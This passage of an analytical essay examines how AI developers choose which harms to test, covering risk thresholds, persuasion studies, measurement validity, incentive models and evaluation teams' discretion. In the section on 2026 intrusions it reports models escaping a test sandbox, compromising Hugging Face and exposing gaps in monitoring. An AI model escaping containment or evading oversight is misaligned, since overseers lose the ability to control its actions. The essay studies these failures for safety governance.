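Google DeepMind's new category covers models that people could misuse to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors" in high-stakes contexts, according to Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025). The company told Axios that it had built a new set of tests for this, some with human participants. In the type of human study that Google DeepMind (2026) describes, researchers record participants' attitudes on a subject, then randomly assign each person to one of three groups. One group uses no AI, one talks to a model that has no explicit instruction to steer them, and one talks to a model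 that does. Afterwards, the researchers measure attitudes again, check whether participants' behaviour has changed, and tell them what the study was about. They assess both how well manipulation works and how readily a model attempts it.

A study like this weakens any claim that persuasion is impossible to measure before release, but it doesn't settle whether persuasion is severe enough to track. Shifting someone's opinion in an experiment is very different from changing an election, and Google DeepMind calls its threshold for manipulation "exploratory". Still, the company thought the subject was important enough to include in its framework and to recruit people for a study. OpenAI, working from much the same principle, thought neither was worthwhile. Which risks get tested first evidently depends a lot on the judgment of whoever decides what counts as severe.

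OpenAI returned to manipulation in May 2026, in the *Frontier Governance Framework* that it keeps for legal purposes. That framework's definition of severe harm includes incidents that kill more than 50 people or cause $1 billion in losses, a far lower threshold than in OpenAI's main framework. It lists harmful manipulation as one of four risks, alongside cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control. It sets out tiers of capability, with examples, for the other three risks but not for manipulation. OpenAI says that it is in the early stages of working out how to assess manipulation, and that monitoring after release may suit it better than testing a model beforehand. A company can therefore include a harm on its official list without having any test for it that could delay a launch.

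Google DeepMind's and OpenAI's definitions don't cover emotional dependence very well. Google DeepMind's describes someone misusing a model to change other people's beliefs, and OpenAI's examples are influence operations and election interference. But a lonely person who talks to a friendly chatbot every night may be harmed without anyone misusing it.

### A worked example

The argument for severe risks is at bottom a calculation, even when nobody writes it down. A developer with limited weeks should spend each one where it prevents the most harm. The harm a test prevents depends on how likely the harm is, how large it would be, and how much of it the test would let the developer avoid. Dividing by the length of the test gives a figure for each week of work:

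expected harm avoided per week = probability × size × share prevented ÷ weeks of testing

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance, over its lifetime, of helping someone cause an outbreak that kills 100,000 people. Testing for this risk takes ten weeks and would prevent a fifth of the expected harm. The same model has a 1 in 2 chance of giving bad medical advice that kills 40 people. Testing for that takes four weeks and would also prevent a fifth of the expected harm.

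| | Outbreak, at 1 in 1,000 | Outbreak, at 1 in 10,000 | Medical advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected deaths | 100 | 10 | 20 |
| Deaths avoided by testing | 20 | 2 | 4 |
| Weeks of testing | 10 | 10 | 4 |
| Deaths avoided per week | 2.0 | 0.2 | 1.0 |

If the probability of the outbreak is 1 in 1,000, a week spent testing for it saves twice as many lives as a week spent testing medical advice, but at 1 in 10,000 it saves only a fifth as many. The two save equally many at 1 in 2,000, and a developer cannot determine from existing data whether the true probability is higher or lower than that.

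Someone who thinks the two probabilities are equally likely to be right might average them. The average is 0.00055, which puts the outbreak narrowly ahead at 1.1 deaths avoided per week. The higher estimate contributes nearly all of that. This is a serious argument for testing the severe risk first, since a developer can do so without believing that an outbreak is likely. It is also a weakness in the method, because whoever suggests the most alarming number has a lot of influence over the schedule. If somebody persuades the team that there is a one-in-ten chance that the true probability is 1 in 100, that possibility alone adds 2 deaths avoided per week, which is enough to put the outbreak first.

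The table's averages also don't show that the first week of testing usually finds the most common faults. If the first week on medical advice would save three of the four lives, it would do more good than an average week on the outbreak, even at the higher probability. So the calculation can support spending most of the time on catastrophes and a week each on several smaller harms, but it gives little support for not testing the smaller harms at all.

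Unlike this calculation, OpenAI's five criteria sort risks into those that pass and those that fail. Two pathways to disaster can both be "plausible" even if one is a thousand times more likely than the other. OpenAI says in its governance framework that it estimates severity and probability for weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, but it gives no figures there that an outsider could put into the formula.

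### Objections and replies

Critics can object that the criteria exclude slow, reversible harms by definition, however large they are. The fifth criterion requires a harm to be "instantaneous *or* irremediable", so a slow harm can meet it only if nobody can undo the harm. Suppose (the figures are again invented) that a chatbot's poor financial advice leaves 100 million people $3,000 worse off each over five years. The total loss of $300 billion would meet OpenAI's bar for severity, but the harm would probably fail the fifth criterion because no one would feel it immediately and better advice could stop it.

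A defender of the criteria can answer that slow harms leave time to respond. If a problem takes five years to develop, a company can find it in the second year and fix it, so testing for it before release is less useful than testing whether a model can help someone build a bioweapon.

The reply holds only if someone watches for the harm after release and is willing to act on it. By the time the pattern is clear, millions of people may rely on the product, and the company may be earning money from the feature that causes the harm. thezvi complains more broadly that the framework applies only to specific, named and measurable risks. It therefore misses dangers nobody has thought of yet, because no one can write a threat model for them.

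A second objection is that probabilities of catastrophe are guesses. No AI-assisted pandemic has happened, so there is no past frequency to estimate from. Defenders can reply that developers can't avoid guessing, because giving every risk equal time also assumes something about how the risks compare. They can add that the tests measure what a model can do, which requires no forecast about attackers. OpenAI says it has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it couldn't rule this out, even without direct evidence. That is a cautious way to handle uncertainty, but OpenAI applies it only to risks already on its list. It also can't rule out serious harm from persuasion, but it treated that uncertainty as a reason to wait.

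Developers can also say that other teams handle the remaining harms. OpenAI states that its wider safety work covers many harms below its severity bar, and there is no reason to doubt that this work exists. But OpenAI's commitments for these harms are weaker than those for the categories it tracks. For a tracked category, it promises to test each covered model, publish the scope of the tests and its reasons for release, and hold back a model that reaches the High level until it has adequate safeguards. For a research category, it promises to develop better tests and to share summaries "where feasible". For persuasion, the framework provides for usage rules and investigations of misuse, but it sets no test result that would stop a release.

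Written commitments don't guarantee resources, even for severe risks. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July and divided the work among other teams. OpenAI says it has not disbanded the team.

### The 2026 intrusions

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing some of its models when they escaped their sandbox, a sealed-off environment for running software safely, and compromised parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) mentions a string of recent cyber incidents reported by every major AI developer. ITPro reports that California has since sued OpenAI, alleging 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", a claim no court has yet tested.

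These incidents strengthen the case for taking cyber capability and loss of control seriously. Before July, a sceptic could have called a break-in by an AI agent speculative. The probability of that kind of harm in the worked example should now go up. However, the breach was far below OpenAI's bar for severe harm, and it is almost no evidence about the probability of an AI-assisted epidemic, which is also on the severe list.

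In its 2025 framework, OpenAI warned that a model with strong cyber skills and the ability to work alone for long periods might get past sandboxes and monitoring, and so undermine the company's control over every other risk. Yet OpenAI made long-range autonomy a research category because it didn't meet the criteria for close tracking, partly because the company's threat model for it wasn't mature enough. The risk turned out to matter within about fifteen months.

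The breach happened during testing, and the weak points were containment and supervision, so more testing for cyber capability would not by itself have prevented it. In its August post, OpenAI said that its monitoring had concentrated on the work it considered riskiest and had not covered every training run or other use of models with tools. It has since extended the monitoring, which uses roughly 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models. The company told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). Even so, the gap in monitoring shows how a sensible ranking of risks can go wrong, because people who watch what they ranked highest have less evidence about whether the ranking was correct.

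Published thresholds also let critics make precise accusations. In Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026), a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode AI and the founder of the Midas Project, a watchdog, both argued that the model behind the July breach appeared to meet OpenAI's own definition of Critical. OpenAI evidently disagreed, since it later named Astra as its first model at that level and said Astra had played no part in the attack. Nobody can make a similar accusation about persuasion or emotional dependence, because OpenAI's framework has no thresholds for them.

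By November, OpenAI had decided to train its frontier models without live internet access and to require a safety review before a model moves to the next stage. Developers were right to respond to a break-in, but that kind of harm gets noticed because it happens on a specific date to a victim with security staff. If developers revise their priorities mainly after incidents like this one, they will learn much less about slow harms than about sudden ones.

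## Why harms that are hard to quantify lose to those that can be counted

Break-ins are easy to count. It is much harder to count the evenings a teenager would have spent with friends if she hadn't been talking to a chatbot. One explanation of what developers leave untested starts from this difference:

1. Organisations put their work into what they can measure.
2. Some harms have no accepted measure.
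3. Those harms therefore get less work, however large they are.

The first step describes only a tendency, since OpenAI has rules against political campaigning that don't depend on any test. But its main framework requires tracked risks to be measurable, which makes the tendency official policy. The second step is true at any given moment, but researchers keep inventing measures. A harm may also lack a measure because nobody has worked on it, in which case neglect causes the lack of a measure rather than resulting from it. The boldest part of the argument is "however large", which implies that a harm could double in size without getting any more attention until somebody finds a way to count it.

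### What makes a harm hard to quantify

Some harms are hard to count because they appear slowly. In *The Watchtower Imperative*, Williams and Scurrell (2026) examine harms that depend on the user's stage of life, such as a teenager's dependency on a companion chatbot. These build up over months of conversation. Williams and Scurrell argue that companies defer them more than any other kind because the harms "surface slowly and attribute poorly".

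Harms are hard to attribute to AI when they have many possible causes. Suppose a law firm finds that its new lawyers write worse contracts than new lawyers did five years ago. The cause may be the chatbot they all use, but it may also be remote work, a change in hiring or supervisors having less time. In contrast, a tester who watches a model break into a practice network knows that the model caused the breach.

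Some harms also depend on context, so a test of stereotypes written in California may miss the ones that hurt people in Romania. People disagree about definitions too. One researcher may count only insulting generalisations as stereotypes, while another includes flattering ones, such as the idea that an ethnic group is naturally good at mathematics.

Loss of skill is slow, has many possible causes and is hard to define. Williams and Scurrell distinguish between handing over a skill you already have, which can simply make you more efficient, and handing over one you are still learning, which they hypothesize may stop you from ever acquiring it. Studies of adults support the general mechanism, but researchers have not yet extended them to people who are still learning the skill. Even a well-measured loss might not be a harm, since few people miss doing long division by hand.

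Williams and Scurrell suggest measures of dependency, including how long users take to end a session, how often they come back, and how much they talk to AI compared with other people. A developer could already get the first two from its own logs. But people also return every day to a good translation tool, so frequent use alone doesn't show dependency.

### Whether a test measures what it claims to

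Psychologists would call this a problem of construct validity. A construct is something abstract that nobody can measure directly, such as intelligence or dependency, and a test has construct validity if it measures the construct its users have in mind. *Validating Claims About AI* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) contrasts constructs with things that testers can measure directly, such as accuracy at arithmetic.

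Salaudeen and colleagues' main example is GPQA, a benchmark of 448 graduate-level science questions that experts with doctorates answer correctly only 65% of the time. A high score is good evidence that a model can answer multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Some developers have cited such scores as evidence of graduate-level scientific reasoning, but Salaudeen and colleagues say this claim requires evidence the benchmark doesn't provide.

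They recommend asking about four other kinds of validity: whether the test covers all the relevant cases, whether it agrees with an established standard, whether its results hold in other settings, and what happens when people use those results. A developer that measured emotional dependency by counting how often its chatbot claims to miss the user would struggle with all four. Users can become dependent on a chatbot that never says this, and there is no established standard for comparison.

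Tests for severe harms have validity problems too. Researchers can't ethically ask volunteers to make a pathogen, so they use substitutes. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google asked experts to judge whether an early Gemini model could accurately answer 50 adversarial questions about weapons. A correct answer doesn't show that a novice could use it. Vaccaro and colleagues would rather measure uplift, people's performance with the model divided by their performance without it. If 10 of 100 volunteers complete a safe stand-in task using a search engine, and 30 of 100 complete it with the model's help, the uplift is 3. When they reviewed uplift studies by Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, they found overly small samples and missing control groups.

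Developers have used measures of doubtful validity to test whether models help with weapons, which weakens the claim that they neglect dependency only because it lacks a good measure. A developer could reply that even rough information about a catastrophe is worth having. That may be right, but the developer would then be choosing risks by severity, and measurability would explain less about which risks get tested than it first seemed to.

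### What practitioners do when no test fits

In *Understanding and Meeting Practitioner Needs When Measuring Representational Harms*, Harvey, Sheng and colleagues (2025) interviewed 12 people whose work included testing systems built on language models. Half worked at big technology companies. Representational harms occur when a system demeans a social group, portrays it less favourably than others or leaves it out, for example by naming only men when a user asks for talented footballers.

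Researchers have published many tests for these harms, but no more than two of the 12 participants used any one of them. All the participants had rejected public tests as too general for their product. One needed workplace scenarios and found only ordinary chat. Another opened a dataset meant to reveal gender bias in hate-speech detectors and found that many of the samples merely contained words about gender. Half the participants distrusted public benchmarks altogether, because a model might have seen the questions during training.

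However, most of them still tried to measure the harm, and many built their own tests from company data. The lack of a suitable public measure therefore led to private tests more often than to no test. Outsiders can't inspect or compare these private tests, which is a problem, but a less serious one than the absence of testing that the argument implied.

Five participants gave a different reason for putting a harm aside. They said they couldn't see how to fix it. "You only have so many hours in a week," one said. Even a harm that is easy to measure can be put aside for this reason. Another participant described having to decide when a number from a test would become a problem. Published research offers little help with that decision, since only 27% of the 791 measures that Rismani and colleagues collected came with an explicit criterion for interpreting the result. They also found no case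 of researchers tracing a measurement of one component, such as the model, to a harm that users experienced.

In an earlier report on the same interviews, *Gaps Between Research and Practice When Measuring Representational Harms* (2024), nine participants thought these harms needed more or different information than harms such as privacy violations. Some also said that colleagues saw no point in measuring demeaning content because they considered a well-trained model so unlikely to produce it, although they had no good way to check this without measuring.

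Harvey and colleagues cold-emailed 73 practitioners, which led to one interview. Many people declined because of confidentiality agreements, and those who accepted probably had more trouble with public tests than most. The study is good evidence of what kinds of obstacles exist, but it can't show how common they are. The interviews also date from the summer of 2024.

### Ten weeks and two harms

Economists have a model of what happens when a worker has two tasks and the employer can measure only one of them well. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses*, wanted to explain why so many employers pay fixed wages even when they have good, objective measures of what their staff produce. In a simple version of the model, a worker chooses how much effort to put into each task, t₁ and t₂, so as to maximise

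a₁t₁ + a₂t₂ − C(t₁ + t₂)

Here a₁ and a₂ are the rewards for a unit of effort on each task. They can include praise and promotion as well as money. C is the worker's cost of effort, which depends only on the total effort. Moving an hour from the second task to the first leaves the cost unchanged and changes the reward by a₁ − a₂. If a₁ is even slightly larger than a₂, the worker gains from every such move and ends up spending no time on the second task.

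Suppose a safety team has ten weeks before a launch and two harms to work on. The company counts results on the first harm, and each week spent on it earns the team 3 points of credit. Nobody counts results on the second, so a week spent on it earns only 1 point, which comes from the team's professional pride. For either harm, each of the first five weeks of work prevents 10 injuries and each later week prevents 4, because the team finds the worst faults first.

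| | Ten weeks on the counted harm | Five weeks on each |
|---|---|---|
| Credit to the team | 30 | 20 |
| Injuries prevented | 70 | 100 |

The team chooses the first column, although the second prevents 30 more injuries. If the uncounted harm were ten times worse, so that each early week spent on it would prevent 100 injuries, the team would still make the same choice. The size of the uncounted harm can't change the choice, because the formula doesn't include the number of injuries.

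A manager who wants the second column can't raise the reward for the uncounted harm, because she has no result to attach it to. She can instead cut the reward for the counted harm from 3 to 1. The team then earns the same however it divides its time, so it has no reason to refuse if she asks for five weeks on each. Weakening the reward for the safety work she can measure therefore prevents more injuries.

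The advice to keep rewards weak fails if people work mainly for the reward. If the cost of effort is 0.15 times the square of the total weeks worked, a team earning 3 points a week chooses to work ten weeks. At 1 point a week, it stops after three and a third weeks and prevents about 33 injuries, fewer than half of the original 70. Weak rewards therefore suit staff who would work the full ten weeks on a flat salary, which probably describes many safety researchers.

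Another remedy is to assign the uncounted harm to a separate team that works on nothing else. Whoever sets the two teams' budgets then decides how much effort each kind of harm gets. If the company judges that person by counted results, the same problem recurs in the budgets.

The model shows what follows if rewards are uneven, but evidence that developers' rewards are uneven has to come from elsewhere. Four of the 12 practitioners Harvey and colleagues interviewed reported limited incentives to measure representational harms, which fits the model but is thin evidence about a whole industry.

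### How this differs from Goodhart's law

People often explain such problems with Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure becomes less reliable once people start aiming at it. If a developer trains its model on the questions in a bias benchmark, the score will improve even if the model treats people no better. The practitioners who distrusted public benchmarks had a similar worry, although a model can also learn test questions by accident.

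Goodhart's law describes how the measure of a counted harm becomes unreliable. In the multitask model, that measure can stay perfectly accurate while a different harm, which nobody counts, gets worse. The two problems need different remedies. A developer can protect a bias benchmark by keeping the questions secret and replacing them regularly, but this would do nothing to reduce dependency. It might even make dependency worse, because managers who trust the benchmark more may attach bigger rewards to it.

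### Persuasion, once somebody paid to measure it

Researchers can test whether a chatbot can change people's minds, even though this sounds hard to measure. In May 2026, while OpenAI was still working out how to assess manipulation, a team from the UK AI Security Institute, the University of Oxford and two other universities finished collecting data from four large persuasion experiments that included two of OpenAI's models.

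*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports on 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with an AI or a human persuader for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the topics, researched them in advance and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They shifted opinion by 8.3 points compared with the control group, and the AI systems shifted it by 4.6 points more.

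The researchers could also test what made the AI persuasive. When they limited it to human writing speed and length, it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. Persuasiveness rose with the number of factual claims in a conversation, and that number predicted it better than the number of accurate claims did.

In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Those who had talked to professional fundraisers gave about 7p more than the control group, and those who had talked to the AI gave about 21p more.

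In September 2026 the team contacted the participants again, and just over two thirds of those from the opinion experiments responded, five to ten months after their conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the researchers could no longer detect the human persuaders' effect or any effect on donations. In all, the team measured a change in opinion, compared it with a human baseline, looked for its cause and followed it for months.

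However, they did not measure harm. Persuading someone to give 21p to a children's charity isn't manipulation, and a developer would still have to decide what kind of influence is wrong and how much is too much. The participants were paid volunteers talking to strangers, and most effects faded. Hackenburg and colleagues leave open whether repeated conversations would sustain or strengthen these effects, which is the most important question for emotional dependency.

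### How far "unmeasurable" means "not yet paid for"

The participants in these experiments earned about £12 an hour. Based on the typical length of a conversation and the number of conversations, their time cost roughly £50,000, excluding questionnaires, staff and software. The fundraisers, at £140 an hour, probably cost about the same again for fewer than 2,000 conversations. A developer that only wanted to know whether its model persuades people could skip the human competitors. A company that trains frontier models could afford even several times this total, so persuasion was "unmeasurable" mostly because nobody had paid to measure it.

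Money does less to reduce delays. The experiments ran for almost seven months before the follow-up and covered both Claude Opus 4.1 and the later Opus 4.6. To keep up with new models, Vaccaro and colleagues suggest using past trials to work out how benchmark scores relate to uplift, predicting each new model's uplift from its scores, and running a new trial when the prediction looks worrying. The same approach could help with dependency, but it would require completed long-term studies. A company that wants to have those studies in 2028 has to start funding them well before then.

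Other fields have quantified harms that develop slowly. Drug regulators require companies to watch for long-term side effects that trials miss, and Williams and Scurrell call this the closest parallel to what they want for AI. They also cite Liu and colleagues (2022), who found that each additional daily hour of social media use was associated with 13% higher odds of depression among adolescents. Such a correlation doesn't show which causes which, but a similar finding about AI use would still give a developer a reason to run a proper trial.

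Basic information about usage already exists. Williams and Scurrell cite a 2025 Common Sense Media survey in which 72% of Americans aged 13 to 17 had used an AI companion. From other answers in the survey, they calculate that about a fifth of those users spent at least as much time with the companion as with friends. That figure describes use, not harm, but it does show where to look for harm.

Some harms are hard to quantify no matter how much money researchers have. If almost everyone in a country reads machine-written text, researchers studying its effect on trust in the news have no unaffected group for comparison. And no study can settle whether a flattering stereotype counts as a harm, because that is a question of values.

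The need for studies with people was already known in 2024, when Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues warned of an "evaluation gap" in *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* and called for new methods to study how AI affects people and society. Most of them worked at Google, which by September 2025 had built manipulation tests with human participants. Whether or not the paper prompted that work, Google started to fill the gap less than two years after its researchers described it.

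### When a bad metric is worse than none

Developers can respond that a poor test of dependency might do more damage than no test. Salaudeen and colleagues warn that benchmarks which miss what matters for safety can make unsafe systems seem safe, or lead to needless restrictions on safe ones. Vaccaro and colleagues describe a related problem called "safetywashing", in which a company presents ordinary progress as progress on safety. This is possible because scores on many safety benchmarks rise as models become more generally capable.

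A plausible metric can also be misleading. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) asked AI models to persuade people to sign real petitions. In the second of two experiments, people who talked to the AI were 19.7 percentage points more likely to sign than a control group. But the versions of the AI that changed opinions most were not those that got the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across 15 versions in the first experiment and 0.18 across eight in the second. Instructing a model to supply information about the issue was among the best ways to change opinions but the worst of eight ways to get signatures.

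The comparison covered so few versions that it could have missed a moderate correlation. Even so, a developer might pick the wrong model if it used opinion change, the measure used in most research on AI persuasion, to find its most influential one.

The multitask example gives a rough idea of how bad a metric has to be before it does more harm than good. Suppose the company adopts a proxy for the uncounted harm and rewards it equally, so that the team spends five weeks on each. The work on the counted harm still prevents 50 injuries. The work on the proxy would prevent another 50 if all of it were useful, but some of it will improve the metric without reducing the harm. The team was preventing 70 injuries before the change, so the proxy work must prevent at least 20, which requires at least 40% of it to be useful. A crude measure could easily meet that threshold. A count of how often a chatbot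 claims to miss its users might not, if users stayed just as attached after the chatbot was trained to stop saying it.

The calculation leaves out the false sense of security that a reassuring number can create. A team that has one may stop reading complaints from users' families, and would then know less than it did before. A developer can reduce this risk by publishing what the proxy leaves out alongside the proxy itself, and by continuing to investigate after a good score. It can also act without a number, based on user interviews, complaints and doctors' reports. This evidence has no threshold, so the staff who read it have to decide what is serious enough to pursue.

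## Safety teams as street-level bureaucracies

In many organisations, junior staff with a long list of cases and a deadline, rather than senior managers, decide what is serious enough to pursue. Political scientists have studied such staff for more than forty years, mostly in schools, police stations and welfare offices. In *Street-Level Bureaucracy*, Lipsky (1980) argued that public service workers in effect make policy through their discretion, the freedom to decide how a general rule applies to a particular case.

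Suppose a city tells its housing caseworkers to help the families in greatest need first. One caseworker has 200 families on her list and time to visit 40. She leaves out families whose forms are incomplete, groups her visits by neighbourhood to reduce travel, and prefers people who keep appointments. These choices are sensible, but the families in greatest need often have incomplete forms and miss appointments. The city therefore ends up with a policy, which no councillor voted for, of helping organised families who live near each other. The caseworker would probably be surprised to hear her work described that way.

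### The conditions and the routines

The workers in Lipsky's book all have goals that are vague or conflict with one another. A police officer, for example, has to keep order and respect people's rights, and it may be hard to do both. These workers never have enough time or money, and more money brings only brief relief, because a clinic that shortens its queue attracts patients who used to stay at home. How well they do the job is hard to measure. Most of their clients can't go elsewhere, even when the service is poor.

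Lipsky contrasts street-level bureaucrats with a drill sergeant, who can get recruits to march in step without knowing anything about their state of mind. The public expects a teacher or a social worker to respond to people as individuals. Someone with 200 cases can do that for a few and needs routines for the rest.

Some routines ration the service. An office can make people wait, or tell them so little about what it offers that fewer of them ask. Other routines simplify the work, for example by sorting clients into types and treating everyone of one type alike. Workers also favour cases that are likely to succeed, which researchers call creaming. An employment office can improve its placement figures this way by concentrating on applicants who would probably have found work anyway. Together, these routines are the policy the public gets, even when it differs from what the legislature wrote.

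### What happens when someone counts the results

The political scientist Evelyn Brodkin studied how performance measures affect this kind of discretion. *Inside the Welfare Contract* (1997) examines a welfare-to-work programme in Chicago that needed high participation figures. Caseworkers filled the available places quickly and spent little time finding out what each person needed. Like the workers in the multitask model, they favoured the result that was counted, but they were also short of time and services to offer, so they raised participation in the easiest way. In Brodkin's account, caseworkers do what they can, which does not closely match either their own wishes or their instructions.

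Homelessness services have a similar tension, because official policy usually gives priority to the most vulnerable household, while agencies often judge caseworkers by how many households stay housed. Pokharel, Das and Fowler (2026), in *Budgeting Discretion*, point out that the most vulnerable household may not be the one that would benefit most from a place. *Discretionary Trees* (2023), which used machine learning to study caseworkers' decisions, found that caseworkers used their discretion mostly for less vulnerable people. This looks like creaming, but the caseworkers also tended to improve outcomes, without seeing the predictions the researchers used to check them. Giving scarce flats to the people they can help may be reasonable, and a safety team could make the same defence of working on harms it knows how to fix.

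### From the welfare office to the evaluation team

No published study appears to have applied this theory to evaluation teams at frontier developers such as OpenAI or Anthropic. Applying it to them is therefore an analogy, supported by studies of people who do similar work elsewhere.

| Public service | Evaluation team |
|---|---|
| Help those in greatest need | Prevent serious harm |
| More clients than caseworkers | More harms, languages and model versions than testers |
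| A shorter queue attracts more clients | A more capable model needs more tests |
| Clients wait | Slow studies wait until after release |
| Standard forms and client types | Existing benchmarks and keyword lists |
| Preference for clients likely to succeed | Preference for harms the team can measure or fix |

Developers' documents support some of the right-hand column. OpenAI's preference for quick, repeatable tests is one example, and its partial monitoring before the July breach was a form of rationing. Interviews are the best evidence of what happens inside a team.

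For *Organization Matters* (2025), Ren, Cheon and Li interviewed 17 people in China who red-team generative AI or work closely with those who do. They included company testers, contractors, a product manager and university researchers, and more than half had under a year's experience. None worked on dangerous capabilities at a large American developer. *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023) draws on 25 interviews, mostly with current or former ethics staff at technology companies. It describes the industry before frontier safety frameworks became common.

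In *Assessing the Fairness of AI Systems*, Madaio, Egede and colleagues (2022) asked practitioners how they plan fairness tests and also watched them plan. They recruited 33 practitioners from ten teams at three technology companies. Seven of the teams attended two 90-minute workshops, where each planned a test of whether its own product worked worse for some groups of people. The products included chatbots, text prediction and fraud detection. This study also predates the current generation of models, but its task is close to the one examined here because the teams had to decide which groups were worth testing for.

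### Goals that staff have to interpret

When Ren and colleagues asked testers whom they were trying to protect, the answers were vague and didn't match. One tester said people who easily believe misinformation, another said teenagers, and a third said only the customers of an e-commerce platform. Nobody seems to have told the testers whom to protect, so they decided for themselves.

Ethics staff in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* met the same problem when they recommended fairness tools to engineers. The engineers wanted to know what score to aim for, such as 80% or 85%, but often there was no clear answer or legal standard. A staff member who names a figure anyway is making policy, probably without meaning to.

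Goals can also conflict openly. One team that Madaio and colleagues studied built software to detect fraudulent money transfers. The fraud specialists wanted the model to be as strict as possible, while the business side wanted to avoid flagging almost every client. One team member said this "came close to becoming a literal fight". The team eventually met with both sides together, without including the people whose honest transfers the software might block. They reached a workable compromise on overall performance, but the team couldn't decide how to measure fairness without consulting both sides again.

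### Choosing whom to test for

Every team in Madaio and colleagues' workshops named more groups of people than a single test could cover, so the researchers asked how they would choose. Participants argued about this more than any other part of the workshops and reached little agreement. Some wanted to start with the most severe harms. They usually couldn't measure severity because they had no regular contact with the people affected, so they proposed relying on their own impressions. Others suggested groups they already had data on, or considered publicity and important customers.

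Three of the seven teams considered how easy a problem would be to fix. A participant working on text prediction mentioned British English, which the team could improve quickly. The researchers note that speakers of British English are unlikely to be the people the system serves worst. A team that ranked problems by severity would hardly have put them near the top, but an office that favours cases likely to succeed might well do so.

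Ethics staff did something similar with their colleagues. They put more effort into product teams that cared about the subject, and sometimes gave up entirely on teams that were indifferent or annoyed. This is an efficient way to get changes made, but the products whose developers care least may get the least scrutiny. Crowdworkers can save effort more easily, by looking for the most obvious faults. *Security practices in AI development* (2025) cites a 2024 finding that they test the "lowest hanging" vulnerabilities.

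Other routines simplify the test itself. Several of the teams in the workshops lacked data on different groups and considered asking their own company's employees for it. One participant objected that this would give them data only from people who type and talk like the people building the system. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) summarises a 2023 study which found that some practitioners with a fairness toolkit run every measure in it without knowing which ones suit their product. They avoid having to choose, and usually get at least one good result to report.

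### Would a list from above help?

Participants in the workshops often didn't want this discretion. One of them asked for a company-wide list of groups, drawn up by linguists and researchers, that every team would have to consider. Such a list would save each team from starting from scratch and make their choices more consistent. Madaio and colleagues suspect that some participants also wanted to avoid responsibility for the decision, which is understandable, since a junior data scientist has little authority to decide which ethnic groups to leave until later.

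Ren and colleagues describe testers who worked from lists of banned or sensitive terms. One participant helped check a social media company's bot that writes comments under users' posts. Four people divided a list of banned keywords between them, and their meetings covered only the words on it. An outside expert who tested a government chatbot received between four and five thousand sensitive terms and wrote prompts to see whether the chatbot would repeat them. Such tests could miss harm done in ordinary words, such as a comment that humiliates a teenager.

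A list shifts discretion to whoever writes it, and testers may then stop looking for anything else. As a compromise, the workshop participants wanted the company to provide the list and each team to adapt it and set priorities for its own product. This keeps each team's knowledge of its product in the process, but it also leaves the team with the part of the decision that had caused the arguments.

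### Days instead of weeks

Red-teaming often starts late. Eleven of the people Ren and colleagues interviewed said it began after developers had built the software, and four mentioned it starting just before public release. By then, a serious finding means expensive changes. On the fifth day of one test, a manager hinted that the red team should let the blue team (the defenders) win because this would avoid a lot of trouble later.

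Deng and colleagues reviewed 161 studies of people working on what the industry calls responsible AI, which includes fairness, privacy, transparency and safety. More than 120 of the studies mention that companies give this work lower priority than other AI development. Many describe severely understaffed teams that have to fit their tests into product developers' timetables. Some practitioners said they had checked a system for bias only superficially and would have done a deeper analysis with more time. These problems tend to be worse at start-ups than at large companies.

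But much of this evidence comes from asking people about their own jobs. Of the 161 studies, 106 used interviews and only two ran controlled experiments. People who ran a shallow test will probably blame the deadline before their own training. Deng and colleagues also report that more than 120 papers found a lack of expertise among the staff responsible, which more time wouldn't fix.

Their review also contains evidence that testing is not always improvised. In studies from before 2023, one motivated person often did the fairness testing after a public complaint. Since then, more companies have set up dedicated roles and regular procedures, and some developers told researchers that testing had become a habit. Some practitioners now have performance targets that include documenting their evaluations. These changes should make neglect depend less on which staff are involved, but Brodkin's research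 suggests that staff may start to produce documents just to meet the target.

The best recent account of time pressure in testing frontier models concerns outside testers. In July 2026, Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reported that some testers were getting days instead of weeks to study a model before its release. Researchers often share a single connection that limits how fast they can send requests, so they use up their allowance before finishing a large test. Most of the people quoted work or have worked for independent evaluators. A developer's own staff have better access, and the article doesn't establish that their deadlines have shrunk by as much.

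A shorter deadline changes which tests people run as well as how many. Suppose a tester has four automated tests that take a day each, an exercise with outside experts that takes eight days, and a study of users' emotional dependence that takes six weeks. With three working weeks, she can run the automated tests and the expert exercise. With four days, she can still run all the automated tests, but not the expert exercise. Neither deadline leaves time for the user study, so emotional dependence would go untested even if everyone thought it was important.

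Budgets also limit which tests get run. The evaluation company EquiStamp received a request for a harder version of a popular cybersecurity benchmark, in which models would have to find and exploit serious unpublished flaws in software. Its chief executive told Axios that the company would need to buy information about such flaws, at $50,000 to $100,000 per flaw. A modest set of 20 would cost $1 million to $2 million. Existing tests are cheap and familiar, but many frontier models now score so highly on the routine ones that the results do little to distinguish them. A tester with a small budget might still reasonably keep using these tests.

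### Where the analogy strains

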